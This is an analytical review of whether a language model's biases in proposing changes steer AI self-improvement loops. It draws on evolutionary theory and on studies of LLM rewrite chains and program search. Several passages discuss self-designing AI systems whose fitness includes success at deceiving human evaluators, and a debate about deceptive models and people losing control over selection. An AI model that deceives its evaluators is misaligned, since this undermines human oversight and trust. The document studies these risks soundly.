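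Wild species of *Bicyclus* fit the experimental result. Eyespots on the same wing often differ in size but keep much the same balance of black and gold. In colour, then, the species have diverged in the direction that development favours, as fly wings have. But a match between a bias and the direction of evolution doesn't by itself prove that the bias caused it, and the two cases differ in how they respond to selection. Ten generations of strong selection could barely separate the eyespots' colours, which suggests that development did limit their evolution. Fly wings change readily when breeders select on them, yet they hardly changed in the wild.

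## Does the biological argument apply to changes written by a language model?

A language model reads the task, and often the results of earlier tests, before it proposes a change, so its proposals can depend on the goal, whereas mutations in *Bicyclus* butterflies didn't depend on which eyespots the breeders wanted. The biological formulas still describe much of what happens in a self-improvement loop, but several of their assumptions fail. Some of these failures weaken the influence of a bias and others strengthen it.

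### Matching the quantities

*When Large Language Models Meet Evolutionary Algorithms*, a review, lists programs in which a language model replaces the random mutation used in older evolutionary software. The biological terms translate simply to these programs. The mutation rate μ becomes p, the chance that a single proposal is of a particular kind. The mutation supply Nμ becomes kp, where k is the number of candidates the loop tests per round. The chance of fixation, π, becomes the chance that the loop keeps a candidate after testing it.

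The probability of fixation, π, behaves differently in software. In organisms, doubling a small advantage roughly doubles a mutation's chance of fixation. But a loop that tests one candidate at a time and keeps every improvement has a π close to 1 for any improvement the test can detect. The second factor in the ratio equation is then about 1, so the odds between two improvements are just the odds of proposing them. If a familiar change adds one point to the score and is proposed ten times as often as an unfamiliar change that adds five, the loop accepts the familiar one first in ten cases out of eleven, despite its smaller gain. Bias in proposing changes therefore has more influence over the next step in such a loop than in the origin-fixation model.

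Fisher's calculation also comes out differently, because it relied on mutation being rare, and a proposer might add the same habit to one edit in 20. If versions with the habit leave 20% fewer descendants, the formula f = u/s gives 0.05/0.2, so a quarter of all versions would carry it despite selection. If the habit doesn't affect test scores and no later edit removes it, half of all lineages would carry it after about 14 edits. At Fisher's rate of one in a million, that would take about 690,000 generations. So the pressure that Fisher could dismiss in organisms may be strong in software, at least for features that do little or no harm to test scores.

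### How many candidates does it take?

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of proposals are of an unfamiliar kind and that any of these would outscore any familiar proposal. The loop tests k independent candidates per round and keeps the best. It therefore keeps an unfamiliar proposal unless all k candidates are familiar, so the chance of keeping one in a given round is 1 − 0.99^k. The table also gives the chances for a kind that appears once in a million proposals and for one that never appears.

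| Candidates per round | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Never proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 10 | about 10% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 0 |

A 99-to-1 bias determines the winner in almost every round when the loop tests one candidate, but in almost no rounds when it tests 1,000. Raising the unfamiliar kind from 1% to 10% of proposals multiplies its chance of winning by 10 when the loop tests one candidate, by 6.8 when it tests 10, by 1.6 when it tests 100, and by almost exactly 1 when it tests 1,000. The effect declines with more candidates, just as β declined with a larger mutation supply.

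Even a loop that tested 10,000 candidates in every round would produce a one-in-a-million proposal in only about 1% of rounds. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a search in which roughly that many agents worked at once. OpenAI announced the search in September 2026, and it reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in about 88 hours.

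A proposal can be that rare because it needs several unlikely changes at once. Three changes, each with an independent 1% chance, appear together once in a million proposals. If each change also raises the score by itself, the loop can collect them one at a time. At 100 candidates a round, it would find each change in about 1.6 rounds and all three after about 470 candidates, instead of a million. Selection can reach Dawkins's rare beetle in the same way, provided each figure along the way improves on the one before it.

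If a model has no chance of proposing a design, generating more candidates won't produce it. But a small chance is hard to tell from zero. Twist and colleagues collected 4,000 answers, and none used Rust. If every answer had the same chance of using Rust, that result would still be compatible with a chance of about 0.075%. At that rate, Rust would appear in about half the rounds of a loop that tests 1,000 candidates per round.

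The example also generously assumes that every unfamiliar proposal beats every familiar one. If both kinds have the same distribution of scores, the best of k candidates is unfamiliar 1% of the time, however large k is. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If scores follow a bell curve and unfamiliar proposals average one standard deviation better, they win about 15% of rounds with 1,000 candidates. A noisy test has the same effect even when every unfamiliar proposal is truly better, because each of the roughly 990 familiar candidates has a chance at a lucky score. Testing more candidates therefore overcomes a bias only to the extent that the test can distinguish the better kind.

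### Where a loop differs from a population

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the proposer read logs of failed attempts before suggesting a feature. If a log shows the agent overwriting whole files, the proposer is much more likely to suggest a better file editor next. This means that p in the formulas changes from round to round and tends to be higher for changes that would help. In organisms, μ generally doesn't rise when a particular mutation becomes useful.

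Training still influences the model's proposals when it has feedback, because the model uses what it learned from human code to turn the log into an edit. Two models with different training could propose different repairs given the same log. So the bias that matters is what remains after the model has seen the feedback, and measuring its proposals without feedback may exaggerate how narrow they are in the loop.

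The bias may also contain information about what works. *Instrumental succession* compares a language model's initial training to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquired during life, because the model absorbs patterns in proportion to how often people use them. Programmers reuse code partly because it worked, so a common technique is likely to be better than a random one. They also reuse code because they learned it from a textbook or because colleagues can read it, and those reasons may not apply to an AI agent's scaffold. For ordinary engineering, p probably correlates well with merit, but the correlation is unknown for designs that only an AI system would want.

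In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) tried to measure the advantage of informed changes. Spiro collected 935 experiments from 161 publications in which researchers removed or altered part of an AI architecture. Removing a component improved performance in 13% of 568 cases, while 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial in the organisms Spiro used for comparison. Spiro attributes the difference to researchers trying changes they believed might help.

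That seems doubtful, because researchers usually remove a component to show that it matters, so they expect performance to fall. The figure also depends heavily on how the data were collected. None of the 140 experiments that Spiro collected by hand showed a benefit, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted. Humans also devised all the changes, so the study can't show how good a model's proposals are.

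Spiro also lists 14 architectural features that different research groups invented at least three times, including attention (a way for a network to give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input). Spiro's explanation is that few good solutions exist. If so, a loop might arrive at human-like designs even without a biased proposer. But the groups had read many of the same papers, so shared habits could also explain the repetition.

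Language models can also make larger changes at once. In the earlier two-peak example, a population moving one mutation at a time had to lose A before it could gain B. A model can replace A with B in one edit, so the change is an improvement with no loss along the way. This helps most when B is a familiar design. A model can easily rewrite a whole program into a standard form, but a large edit made of unlikely tokens becomes less likely with each token. Large steps may therefore help a loop leave a poor design mainly by moving it to another human-like one.

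An archive also weakens the trap, because it may again select the version that came before A as a parent. If it does so in 5% of rounds, and 1% of proposals from that parent contain B, then B appears about once in 2,000 proposals, so it is delayed rather than permanently blocked. A loop that keeps only its current best version cannot return to that earlier version.

Finally, a new scaffold or retraining can change the proposer during the loop, and its bias can shift far faster than a species' mutation bias evolves.

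### A tree of programs

Two mathematical models published in 2026 describe systems that design their own successors. One of them, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), replaces the landscape with an infinite tree of programs. Each program leads only to new ones, so a lineage never returns to an earlier design. Harris does this because an AI system may share little with its parent after one generation, whereas mutations are small and roughly reversible.

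Let Q_nm be the probability that program m proposes program n as its successor, and let f_m be the fitness of m, meaning the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m at time t, then

y_n(t + 1) = Σ Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

where the sum runs over all programs m. People control f, because they decide what to run. They don't control Q, which follows from how each program happens to work. In the terms used for loops, people own the selection step and the proposer's bias comes with the program.

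Without further assumptions, fitness needn't increase. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program has only one possible successor, which is always less fit. Selection has no effect here because there are never two programs to choose between.

The long-run outcome depends on a quantity Harris calls the lineage exponent. It is the geometric mean, over an unlimited number of generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. Harris proves that a descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent falls below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share. Selection therefore acts on a program's bias in proposing variants as well as on the variants themselves, and an excellent program can still die out because it proposes poor successors.

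That last result applies only weakly to most current loops, in which every version of the agent calls the same frozen language model. Versions can differ in how their scaffolds prompt the model, but they share the weights that produce most of the bias.

Harris then shows that if every program has at least a probability η of proposing a successor no less fit than itself, the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least ηf\*, where f\* is the upper limit of reachable fitness. The population's average fitness can still go up and down forever. A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which afterwards only copies itself. If reachable fitness has a finite limit, average fitness then converges to f\*, and almost all the population ends up with fitness near f\*.

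The proof compares growth rates with aᵗ, where a is a fitness level slightly below f\*. Some locked programs are fitter than a, and their numbers grow faster than aᵗ. All other programs can grow no faster than aᵗ, because any unlocked program fitter than a loses at least a fraction η of its offspring to the locked group. The locked, highly fit programs therefore take over.

"Reachable" means that a chain of proposals leads to the program, each with a probability above zero, from ancestors that people were willing to run. The size of those probabilities doesn't affect the limit. In one of Harris's examples, each program has a better and a worse successor, with equal chances, and the population's long-run growth rate approaches the maximum of 2. The same argument works if the better successor has only a 1% chance. It fails if that chance is zero.

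This is a rigorous version of the claim that bias only delays adaptation, but it leaves out the hardest part of the delay, which is the wait for a rare program to appear. Harris treats the population as a continuous quantity, so a program with a one-in-a-million chance of being written immediately makes up a millionth of the offspring. Suppose its fitness is 1.1, the familiar alternative's is 1, and both then copy themselves exactly. The rare program becomes as common as the familiar one after about 145 generations. A real loop testing 1,000 candidates per generation would wait about 1,000 generations, on average, for the rare program to appear. During that time the loop might stop, or build on the familiar design in ways that make the rare one useless.

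Harris acknowledges other limits of the model. Its programs can't merge code, communicate or change their proposals in response to the rest of the population. The convergence result also doesn't hold if fitness has no upper limit, because programs with very low fitness may then keep appearing in large numbers.

Harris also considers fitness that is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. Under η-locking, both rise to their highest reachable values. The proof assumes that proposals for the two vary independently, so that a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. This assumption fails if the proposer has learned to associate the two or to keep them apart.

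### Searching for a moving target

Lo and Zhao ask how quickly a system adapts after its environment changes. Their individuals choose action a with probability f and action b otherwise. In each generation, a succeeds with probability p and b succeeds if a doesn't, and only those who chose the successful action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. Otherwise it loses, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

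p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In Lo and Zhao's main numerical example, p jumps from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the others are still at 0.40. Lo and Zhao compare three ways to adapt. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed and the better lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, the lineage that started at 0.40 also learns, closing a fraction λ of its remaining gap to the best behaviour in every generation, and passes on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, that lineage first generates n variants, each closing a random fraction of the gap up to a maximum ρ. An evaluator keeps the best variant, and the lineage then learns.

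With λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the Darwinian population takes about 145 generations to cut the loss to 1% of the initial value, and the Lamarckian one takes 22. The agent-directed population takes 6.2 if it generates one variant each time and 3.9 if it generates ten. Lo and Zhao prove that the three mechanisms keep this order in the long run if learning is fast enough, which here means a λ above about 0.078.

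They also calculate that extra variants raise the long-run rate of adaptation by 2G, where G depends on n and ρ. If a variant can close the whole gap (ρ = 1), G is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit but more and more slowly. If ρ is below 1, G can't exceed −log(1 − ρ). Past a certain point, extra variants add very little, because even the best one can close only so much of the gap in one step.

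These theorems apply less to proposal bias than they might seem to, because in them every variant moves toward the evaluator's target. A biased proposer's variants might not. Suppose the system starts at 0.40 and its variants always move toward a human-like behaviour of 0.55, while the evaluator correctly prefers whatever is closest to 0.60. Without the separate learning step, which would pull the system to 0.60 anyway, the system improves in every round until it stalls close to 0.55, having removed about 94% of the initial loss. More variants only bring it to 0.55 sooner. The scores would show fast progress followed by a plateau, which an observer could easily mistake for the best achievable result.

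Lo and Zhao analyse a case in which the evaluator shares the error. Search, evaluation and learning all have the same wrong target, and the lineage converges on it, faster if it generates more variants. A separate lineage with the right behaviour can still take over through natural selection, though this may be slow if the wrong target is nearly right. This recovery requires some lineage to have the right behaviour from the start, because Darwinian selection can't introduce it and Lo and Zhao leave mutation out of the model.

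Their formula for Darwinian adaptation also shows why it matters whether a good design is rare or missing altogether. The time a rare but better lineage needs to spread grows with the logarithm of its rarity, so making it 10,000 times rarer adds only about 114 generations in their example. If a design has yet to appear, making it 10,000 times less likely to arise multiplies the expected wait by 10,000, as in Schaper and Louis's formula for RNA shapes.

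### The dispute over evolvable AI

Biologists and philosophers have also argued about what follows if AI variation is directed. *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels, warns of AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

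They regard directed variation as a reason for alarm. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful random mutations. They would then evolve much faster than organisms do.

Boudry and Friederich (2025) draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same feature. In *The Selfish Machine*, they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents exert more top-down control over it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility.

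In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a journal letter published in July 2026, Boudry objects to Müller and colleagues' suggestion that the Darwin Gödel Machine is getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry considers the system domesticated because people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. This objection concerns selection, but the language model that writes the changes is a second source of human influence, which would remain if people stopped choosing the benchmarks.

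The part of the dispute closest to arrival bias is about deception. Boudry argues that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from people who sometimes deceive, not because selection favoured deceptive models. If anything, developers retrain models to remove deception. In effect, he is saying that a trait can be common because it arrives often, even while selection works against it, as with the habit that a quarter of versions carried.

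Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They add that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare and catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but replies that animal breeders have always done it.

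Both sides are partly right about directed variation, which can speed up adaptation and still come from human sources. But their exchange is mainly about who controls selection and how dangerous it would be to lose that control, and it doesn't settle whether "improvement by design" would lead away from human designs. A model that designs improvements from what it learned in human code may be fast because it tries human solutions first.

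### Predictions for AI loops

The number of candidates, k, is the easiest thing to vary. If the model can propose unfamiliar designs, and they are better in ways the test can measure, the winners should look less like the model's typical output as k rises. If the winners keep the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar designs, either the two kinds are about equally good or the test can't measure the difference. If a whole class of designs never appears, however large k becomes, the model probably can't propose it. Scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so an experiment also has to record the proposals the loop rejected.

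Changing the proposer while keeping the test fixed is more informative. If the proposer's bias has a lasting effect, loops with differently trained proposers should end with different designs, each resembling its own proposer's habits. If the bias only slows the search, the designs should differ early and then converge. If the test alone determines the result, a proposer with no human training should also arrive at human-like designs, given enough time. Two language models make a weak comparison because both learned from much the same human code.

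The structure of the task should also matter. Self-improvement loops should find unfamiliar designs much more often when each step toward them raises the score than when the score rises only after several changes are made together. An archive of earlier designs should help most when an early, familiar improvement blocks a later one. It should make little difference on a task with a single peak, where successive improvements lead to the same best design from any starting point.

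The effect should also vary within a single program. Features that strongly affect the score should respond to selection, while features that don't affect it, such as names and layout, should keep reflecting the model's biases. A loop could then produce an unfamiliar algorithm in ordinary-looking code, and a measure of human-likeness based on style would not detect the change.

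## How narrow are a language model's proposals without selection?

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky removed selection and gave a language model a small program with a one-line instruction to change it. Each valid new program became the starting point for the next change, and each chain continued for 300 changes. The model saw only the current program, so it couldn't check whether its new program repeated an earlier one.

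The programs steer an agent around a grid, using a tiny language with commands for branching, looping and sequencing. A program might tell the agent to turn left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise to move forward. To separate structure from detail, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the branches and loops but leaves blanks for the tests, directions and actions. The skeleton of this example is "if [test] [direction], [action], otherwise [action]". The language has four tests, three directions and four actions, so 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 programs share that skeleton. A chain can therefore produce many different programs without changing their structure.

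### Ten skeletons or 140

The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons in 300 changes, and 87% of chains visited fewer than 20. Random subtree mutation, a standard genetic programming method that replaces a randomly chosen branch with random code, visited about 143, so the programming language allowed many more structures than the model typically visited.

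Most chains found few new programs after the first 50 to 100 changes. Some ended up alternating between two programs. Others stayed among a few similar programs for dozens of changes, then jumped to a different group and got stuck there.

But the instruction's wording made a very large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 more chains with each of four instructions, all from the same starting program.

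| Instruction asked for | Distinct programs (average) | Distinct skeletons (average) |
|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random subtree mutation, no model (from the main experiment) | about 270 | about 143 |

With the "exploratory" instruction, the model found about as many structures as random mutation did. The model could therefore propose most of the structures missing from the other chains, but it rarely did so under other instructions.

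Some of the narrowness may come from the model following its instructions, since many of the 50 instructions asked for small changes. In the main experiment, 20 chains reached 20 or more skeletons, and 15 of those came from five instructions, all of which asked for creative, exploratory or structural changes. But following instructions doesn't explain all of the narrowness, because an instruction to produce a program "that differs from the original" set no limit on the size of the change, yet its three chains reached only 2, 5 and 6 skeletons. Similar wordings could also give very different results. Asking for "structural changes" gave about 50 skeletons, while asking for "a change to the existing structure" gave 4 to 7.

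The choice of model mattered just as much. The researchers tested five models, two of them both with and without reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering). Claude Sonnet 4 settled on a single skeleton almost immediately, and one of its chains contained only 6 programs. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225 skeletons, well above the figure for random mutation, and rarely repeated a program. Reasoning increased variety in both models that were tested with and without it.

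These differences between models are less certain than the differences between instructions, because each model ran only one chain per instruction. All five models are also either small or from 2025. If reasoning increases variety, the median of 10 skeletons may be a poor guide to the models that now run self-improvement loops.

All the results have two other limits. Models have seen very little code in this language, so their proposals may be more or less varied in Python. The study also measured the programs' structure but not their behaviour. One starting program includes a passage that turns the agent right, left, left and right, which leaves it facing the way it began. Random mutation can add a passage like that, and the result counts as a new skeleton. Ten skeletons might therefore include most of the useful behaviour or hardly any of it.

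### Rewriting text and images

Chains in ordinary code seem to settle down too. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Gurkan et al., 2026), GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. The first rewrites changed a lot and later ones changed less and less, though with some prompts the code alternated between a few versions. A good editor should also make fewer changes once code is readable, so this is weaker evidence of a bias than settling in a chain told to keep changing the program.

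In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase ordinary prose, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means a perfect two-step cycle, English sentences scored between 0.60 and 0.86, depending on the model. The cycle persisted when four different models took turns.

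However, these chains involved some selection. In each round, Wang and colleagues generated ten paraphrases and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, which favours typical wording. The cycles weakened when they picked one at random instead. Paraphrasing also makes it easy to return to the original text, because that text is always a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. Many small edits to a program, such as changing "left" to "right", are also easy to reverse.

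Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites, using six models and three tasks: rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it and continuing it. They measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity, then fitted a line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial

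If the slope s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves every text toward I/(1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose texts of 100 and 1,000 characters end up at 420 and 600 characters. Then I is 400 and s is 0.2, so both texts should approach 500 characters with more rewriting. The attractor's strength is 0.8.

The loosest task, continuing the text, had the strongest attractors, as measured by a small slope. A small slope shows only that the final text no longer depends much on the initial one, so the range of results needn't be narrow. A chain that moved freely among texts of every length would also have a slope near zero. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the mutation chains, where permission to explore increased variety.

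Toxicity did narrow, quickly reaching a peak near zero, probably because developers train models to avoid it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten the texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them, so a model can have a consistent bias that other models don't share.

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe that picture for the next round. They ran 700 chains of 100 rounds, starting from 100 deliberately varied scenes. The final images fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. A chain that began with a prime minister reading strategy documents ended with a luxurious red room.

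The figure of 12 groups is uncertain because the clustering method always divides the images into some number of groups. It found more groups when Hintze and colleagues analysed each randomness setting separately. Descriptions were also limited to 50 words, which forced each round to discard detail. Still, the images visibly resembled one another, and 16 combinations of other models also drifted toward generic scenes.

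These chains show that small biases can accumulate over many rewrites, even if each rewrite looks reasonable. They all used frozen models, unlike chains in which each model is trained on the previous one's output.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that a loop may not escape one model's habits by switching to another, because different models tend to be narrow in similar ways. They asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions, such as requests for slogans or metaphors, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. To compare two answers, they converted each to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how closely the lists matched on a scale where 1 is identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while unrelated answers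 scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and vocabulary. In the same data, answers that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues call the figure for unrelated answers only a reference for the scale, so it can't show how much of the similarity is surprising.

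The effect is smaller after accounting for this criticism, but it remains. In the original study, about 61% of same-question pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The rest used many other images, such as a pickpocket and a glacier, so the models shared a strong bias towards the river but weren't limited to it.

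People also compare time to a river, so a fair test has to compare models' answers with human ones. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) did this and found that in 245 of 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more similar than different people's answers were. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models whose answers became incoherent in languages other than English. This is decent evidence that the question alone doesn't explain the similarity between models, though only about three people answered each prompt.

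*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) provides similar evidence for code. It compared solutions by 24 models with human solutions to 1,000 programming-contest problems, using a score that roughly counts distinct approaches. The score is 1 if all the solutions are the same and equals the number of solutions if they have nothing in common. Human solutions scored 14.27, while 50 attempts by the most varied model scored 4.84.

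Combining all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69. Gemma 4 31B alone reached 8.83 when repeatedly asked for a solution unlike its earlier ones. On problems where equal numbers of model and human solutions could be compared, this method produced about 70% as much variety as humans did. Different models seem to favour many of the same algorithms, and asking directly for something new helps more than asking another model.

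*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that changing the model adds more variety than changing the prompt. But unlike the other study, it measured differences in how programs are written and structured, so two models using the same algorithm could still look different. Its finding about prompts also covers only the ones it tried, which made little difference, and the mutation chains show that the effect depends heavily on which prompts a researcher tries.

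### Narrow proposals needn't be human-like

Suppose programmers solve a problem by method A 60% of the time, method B 30% and method C 10%. A model that always uses A is narrow and human-like. A model that always uses an unfamiliar method D is just as narrow but isn't human-like, and counting skeletons wouldn't distinguish it from the first model. A model that uses A, B and C in the same proportions as the programmers is human-like but not narrow.

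None of the repeated-rewriting studies compared its chains with chains of human edits. Hintze and colleagues point out that people also drift toward what they find familiar when they pass stories or pictures along a chain. Perez and colleagues cite one earlier study in which models favoured the same kinds of content as people, and another in which models strongly preferred factual information and people didn't, so repetition can amplify habits that people don't have.

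Jangra and Muresan made a more direct comparison using the contest problems, looking at two known ways of solving each one. Models tended to use whichever was more popular among people (a correlation of about 0.70). In the example above, this is closer to always using A than to using D. When they asked each model for the approach it didn't use by default, the share of solutions using that approach rose from 15% to 35%, so models could often use the less familiar method, but it remained hard to get them to do so.

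That study compares a crowd of programmers with individual models, but a single programmer asked for 25 solutions might also repeat the same idea. The crowd is still a relevant comparison, because many people with different training contributed to the designs that a self-improvement loop might replace. A problem that is harder to fix is that the score relies on another AI model to classify which solutions differ, and that model may count an unusual coding style as a different algorithm.

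Model code differs most from human code in style. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that programs by different language models were statistically closer to one another than to human programs in every programming language it tested. Most of the gap came from variable and function names, but a smaller difference in structure remained. Statistical models fitted to human code predicted AI code fairly well, while those fitted to AI code predicted human code much less well. One would expect this if AI code mostly used a limited part of the human range. A model could therefore choose the most popular human algorithm but write it in a way that few people would.

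Less varied proposals aren't necessarily worse. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), language models' product ideas were less varied than people's but included exceptionally strong ones. People explored more unusual ideas, which buyers often found less appealing. If the same holds for code, some of the unusual designs that models don't propose would fail the test anyway. The loss would come from missing the rare one that turns out much better.

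Language models can reach the human level of variety. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that embeddings can exaggerate the gap between people and models, because they treat two differently worded versions of one idea as different ideas, and people vary their wording more. The study compared the meanings of product ideas from people and models given matching instructions. When models took on different personas and reasoned step by step, their ideas were more varied than people's. However, the study tested separate product ideas, not hundreds of successive edits to one program.

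## What survives when a language model proposes and a test selects?

A test can reject a model's most typical proposals, so narrow proposals need not lead to narrow results. Program search is a good place to check this because it can record every attempt. It applies the usual loop of proposing, testing and storing to a program, and a person supplies the code that scores each version.

Two Google DeepMind systems established the method. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of proposals from small models. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals from stronger models. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch built larger cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had found, and AlphaEvolve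 improved some algorithms for multiplying matrices.

### Which edits help

Record-breaking scores don't show how the programs improved. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four search systems and five models on 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. Another language model sorted the roughly 10,500 edits into nine types and gave most edits more than one label. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits separately and chose exactly the same labels as the model for about three-quarters of them.

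The most common edit was tuning, which changes numbers such as a step size but not the algorithm. Three rarer types of edit raised the score more often. The odds ratio was 3.58 for edits that changed which libraries a program used, 1.61 for edits that made it do the same work faster, and 1.55 for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm. If other edits succeeded 20% of the time, these three types would succeed about 47%, 29% and 28% of the time.

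The models therefore had an arrival bias toward edits that helped less often. Correcting it wouldn't necessarily lead away from human designs, because a library is packaged human work. In Pelleriti and colleagues' example, the edit seems to have replaced a placeholder with more than 120 lines built on JAX and Optax, two libraries for numerical computing. Almost any working program would have raised the score in that case. The figure for libraries is also the least reliable of the three. It rests on 104 edits, some edits of this type remove a library instead of adding one, and this was the only type for which the model's labels failed the check against human labels.

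The preference for tuning persisted after selection. Among edits that set a new best score for their run, tuning was 1.32 times as common as among all edits. Library changes were 1.34 times as common, and faster code 1.49 times. Pelleriti and colleagues don't list replacing part of the algorithm among the over-represented types, perhaps because a new algorithm often beats a weak parent without beating the best program so far.

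Some of the preference for tuning probably comes from the software around the model. On one contest task, a DeepSeek model could write its edits as diffs or as whole new programs. With diffs, 20% of the changed lines were old lines with new numbers, compared with 2% for whole programs. A full rewrite changes more lines, so the share would fall somewhat even if the model tuned just as much. The share also depended on the model, reaching 44% with a Gemini model on the same task.

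### Short lineages and returning code

The winning program was usually a close descendant of the starting one. Half the winners were within six edits of the starting program in mathematics and within four in the contests. Most proposals were on branches that contributed nothing to the winner. With so few steps, a program can easily stay near its starting point, whatever the proposer's bias. A hundred rounds may also be too few for a search to use up its most common helpful edits, as the simulated populations of Tuffaha and colleagues did.

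Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned about six numbers in each with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try. With only 24 trials per program, tuning improved 22 of the 36. For 15 mathematics programs, they compared the tuned score with the best score from the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. One run had ended at 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of it gave 0.886.

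In these runs, the search usually found a good enough structure well before it finished, and a tuning program could have achieved most of what the later proposals did. If the model's habits determined that early structure, selection did little to change it afterwards.

The jump from 0.521 to 0.886 also means the search had badly underrated one of its programs. A good algorithm with poor settings can score lower than a worse one with good settings. This probably affects unfamiliar algorithms most, because the model has seen fewer examples of settings that suit them.

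Deleted code also kept coming back. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines repeated lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. That figure includes lines that returned with different numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, according to the appendix, although Pelleriti and colleagues describe the repeated lines as identical to the deleted ones. In one run, a cooling rate of 0.99992 disappeared and returned twice within 14 rounds. The share of repeated lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, though some rise is inevitable because the stock of deleted lines keeps growing.

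The chains in *Mutation Without Variation* also kept returning to earlier programs, and adding a test evidently doesn't stop this. But the cause may be different in program search, where the prompt often includes earlier programs, so a model can copy an old line from them instead of repeating a pattern it learned in training.

Pelleriti and colleagues then reran the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical rerun reached 76% of the original score. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible but the program isn't. That seems too strong, because a new program can score 76% of the record without improving on its parent. In one case the reruns did no better than the parent and still scored 96% of the record. Programs also count as different if they differ by a single character, so the reruns may have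 used the same algorithm. The records do look like lucky draws, since the same prompt usually produced something worse.

### How much does repeated selection add?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared program search with two much simpler methods. The first sampled many independent programs from a model and kept the best. The second worked in rounds, with the model shown a random sample of its earlier working programs, regardless of score. On nine mathematics problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat the search system ShinkaEvolve on four, and sampling in rounds did so on six. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

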